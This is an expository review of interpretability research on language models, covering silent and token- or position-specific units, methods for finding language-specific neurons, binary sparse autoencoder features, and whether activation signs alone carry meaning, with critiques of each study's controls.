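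### Units that never fire, and units for tokens or positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU units, they could use a simpler analysis based only on whether each feed-forward unit was on or off.

In some layers of a 66-billion-parameter language model, over 70% of units stayed off throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These silent units were almost all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

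Other units in the first half fire only for particular tokens. Voita and colleagues call a unit a token detector if it meets two conditions for a group of one to five tokens:

1. The unit is on at least 95% of the time when each of these tokens is the current input.
2. These tokens account for at least 95% of the times it is on.

One token detector fires for "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its feed-forward units. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers combined covered over 10,000, because different layers mostly covered different tokens. In smaller models, the number of detectors rose and then fell with depth. Models with at least 13 billion parameters had many from the first layer onwards.

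Over 80% of the detectors had outgoing weights that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them. Voita and colleagues infer that the model actively removes information about the current token as it builds a prediction of the next one. Their evidence is the direction of the weights, which shows what each unit adds to the residual stream but not how removing the unit would change the final output.

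Some units depend on a token's position in the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a unit's bit and the position:

I = (1/T)·Σ [f_t·log(f_t/f) + (1 − f_t)·log((1 − f_t)/(1 − f))],

where T is the number of positions, f_t is the share of texts in which the unit is on at position t, and f is its average over all positions. They selected units with I above 0.05. This is a low threshold. With natural logarithms, a unit that is on for 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second half would pass, while a unit that is always on in one half and always off in the other would score 0.69.

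The clearest examples are ten units in the second layer of the smallest model. They switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, so together they cover all 2,048 positions. Oscillating units were common in models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones. When Voita and colleagues trained their own small models, oscillating units appeared only after long training. They never appeared in a model without built-in position information, although that model had other positional units.

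Unlike the other models, the 350-million-parameter model had no silent units, and its activity was not sparse in the same way. It applies normalisation after each block, whereas the others apply it before. The number of silent units therefore depends on architecture as well as size.

### Finding units for a language from how often they fire

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used firing frequency to find units associated with a language. Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), has four steps:

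1. Run the model on text in seven languages, with 100 million tokens for each.
2. For each unit, record the share of tokens in each language for which the gate is on.
3. Divide these shares by their sum and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Select the 1% of units with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are rarely on in every language.

Suppose a unit is on for 60% of French tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its entropy is 0.95, compared with 1.95 for a unit that is on equally often in all seven.

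In Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, this method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million units. The second layer had around 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four layers had over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues then set the selected units' activations to zero, one language at a time, and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Language | Units selected | Normal rating | Random units off | Own units off |
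|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Switching off less than 0.3% of the units clearly damages the model's performance in a language. Random units are a weak control, though, because the selected units fire unusually often and lie mostly in the first and last layers. The damage also spreads to related languages. Switching off the Spanish units lowered the French rating to 2.57, almost as low as switching off the French units did.

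Tang and colleagues also steered the model by raising a language's units to their average activation in that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. This intervention sets activation magnitudes, so it does not show that the on/off states alone control the output language.

One study compared firing frequency with magnitude by replacing each unit's frequency with its mean activation. The units selected this way were less language-specific, and switching off the Indonesian ones also affected Spanish. But this may be a poor way to use the magnitudes, because a mean SiLU activation can be negative and entropy requires shares between 0 and 1.

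### Comparing frequency with the full range of activations

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses activation magnitudes more fully. For each unit, it draws a histogram of gate activations in each language and measures how much each pair overlaps. It then selects units for which the histograms of one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with the rest.

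In Llama-3.1-8B, the method selected 2,972 units as specific to one language, while LAPE selected 4,587. The researchers then replaced each unit's activation with its average in the other languages. Accuracy on a reading test in the affected language fell by 4.94 points with the new method's units and 2.75 points with LAPE's, while accuracy in other languages barely changed. Moving randomly chosen units by a similar amount had about 1% of the effect on the model's loss, so the size of the change does not explain the result.

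The largest difference was for English, where removing LAPE's units did no measurable damage but removing the new ones did a great deal. Between 63% and 72% of the new English units had a negative average activation in English. Using 68 of them to switch the model from English to another language worked 76% of the time. LAPE's English units worked 1% of the time for that switch, but 97% of the time for switching into English.

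The paper attributes the problem to the loss of negative values when activations become bits, but the entropy score is also partly responsible. A unit that is always off in English and on for 60% of tokens in the other six languages has an entropy of 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95. LAPE would reject this unit even though its bit helps distinguish English from the other languages. A fairer test of whether magnitudes are needed would apply the overlap method to the bits, defining the overlap between two languages as 1 minus the difference in their firing rates. Magnitudes would then be needed only for units whose activations differ between languages without changing sign.

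In the same experiments, the results depended on whether a unit's on/off bit came from its gate or its output. Across units and languages, the gate is on about 25% of the time, whereas the output is positive about 50% of the time. Selecting units by the sign of the output instead of the gate reduced LAPE's selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in others, from 22.8 to 4.5. The histogram method's selectivity fell only from 273.7 to 193.9.

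Other studies question what "language-specific" means. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE can select units that several languages share. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) adds that the score depends on which languages are compared, and tries replacing the threshold of zero with a percentile of each model's activations. In that study, using these units did not help models transfer skills between languages. The units may also respond to writing systems. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese units were the same, which they attribute to shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the broader claim stated in its title.

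*CRANE* (2026) calls a set of units specific to a language only if intervening on them harms the model's performance in that language more than in others, rather than inferring their role from their activity. Considering a set rather than a single unit matters because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found no single unit that controls the output language.

### Forcing learned features to be on or off

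Many units are polysemantic, so researchers often replace them with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's activation vectors from such features. Its encoder computes a strength for each of thousands of features and keeps only a few, such as the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction x̂ and the original vector x:

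x̂ = W_dec·TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Each feature has both an on/off state and a magnitude, and its meaning can change with the magnitude. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one such feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its range, the feature responds to descriptive comments in Python code. At lower strengths, it also responds to many kinds of text unrelated to code.

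To remove this variation, they replaced every positive value after the TopK step with 1, so that a feature adds either its whole direction or nothing. During training, they used the slope of a sigmoid as the gradient of this replacement. Most of their experiments used a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. They also added a direct linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output.

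Another language model, Llama 3.1, wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 passages that activated it. To score the feature, Llama then used the explanation to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. The F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that were correct with the share of activating passages it found. The model classifies a whole passage in the "detection" version and a highlighted token in the "fuzzing" version.

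In SmolLM2-135M, binary features matched or exceeded continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every k tested. But the binary versions reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the language model's prediction error increased more when their outputs were used inside it. Some binary features were also on extremely often. The most frequent one in layer 9 was on for over half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no continuous feature in that layer was on for more than 10%.

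A simple average counts every feature equally, however often it is on. Suppose nine features are each on for 1% of tokens and have an F1 score of 0.9, and a tenth is on for 50% and scores 0.4. The simple average is 0.85, but weighting each score by frequency lowers it to 0.48. With this weighting, binary features in SmolLM2-135M lost their advantage, and continuous features did slightly better overall.

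A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B gave a different result:

| F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features still score higher here after weighting, although their lead on detection shrinks from 0.169 to 0.032. The negative conclusion therefore depends on results from the smaller model, for which Quirke and colleagues averaged three runs. The scores can also be too high. One binary feature for words about searching had a perfect score even though it stayed off for several uses of "search", which the random comparison passages were unlikely to include.

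Another test measured how well a few features could identify concepts in text. According to the paper's text, binary transcoders did worse than continuous ones before a final round of training, but its table shows the binary ones doing better in three of four layers both before and after that round.

### Whether magnitude carries meaning or hides confusion

Quirke and colleagues suspect that binarisation moves information from weak activations into the very frequent features. If so, polysemanticity might be impossible to remove completely, though they say they cannot prove this.

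A less pessimistic explanation is that the frequent features may act as binary digits. A binary feature can add only one fixed amount of its direction, so the transcoder needs several features to represent a quantity that varies. For example, three features that add 4, 2 and 1 units of the same direction can represent every whole number from 0 to 7. If all eight amounts are equally common, each feature is on half the time, and none has a clear meaning alone. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether combinations of the frequent features predict the magnitudes of continuous features.

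The two explanations can both be true. The Python feature shows that a single feature can have unrelated meanings at different magnitudes, while the higher reconstruction error shows that magnitudes also contain information the binary features did not capture. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous features, because only some concepts are matters of degree.

### Which claims about image classifiers have been tested

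Researchers have tested modified versions of two claims from work on small image classifiers on language models. The first is that the signs of activations can classify inputs almost as well as the full activations, and the second is that much of a prediction survives without the magnitudes. These tests used the residual stream, where a value's sign does not act as a gate that turns a unit on or off. None of the language-model studies above repeats the experiments that froze a network's gates and retrained its weights.

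Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested how much information the signs of residual-stream activations carry. On a set of toxic and harmless text, a classifier that counted signs reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 across eight models, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a linear probe on the full activations. In four language models, they then set every magnitude in the final residual vector to 1 and kept the signs. The models retained 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy in predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced this accuracy to zero.

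They also changed signs while the models were running. Flipping the signs associated with a concept made its words less likely, but only after they flipped about 200 to 500 dimensions. In another test, they corrupted the subject of a question, then restored only the original signs at one early layer. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer.

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that signs encode content and magnitudes encode strength. However, a vector's signs also preserve much of its direction. If the coordinates are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, the angle between the vector and its signs is about 37° (a cosine of √(2/π), or 0.80), while two unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are about 90° apart. Keeping the signs would therefore preserve part of the prediction, and shuffling them would destroy it, even if all the meaning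 lay in directions. A better control would rotate the vector at random, take the signs and rotate the result back. If this preserved as much accuracy as taking the signs directly, the signs of the original dimensions would have no special role.
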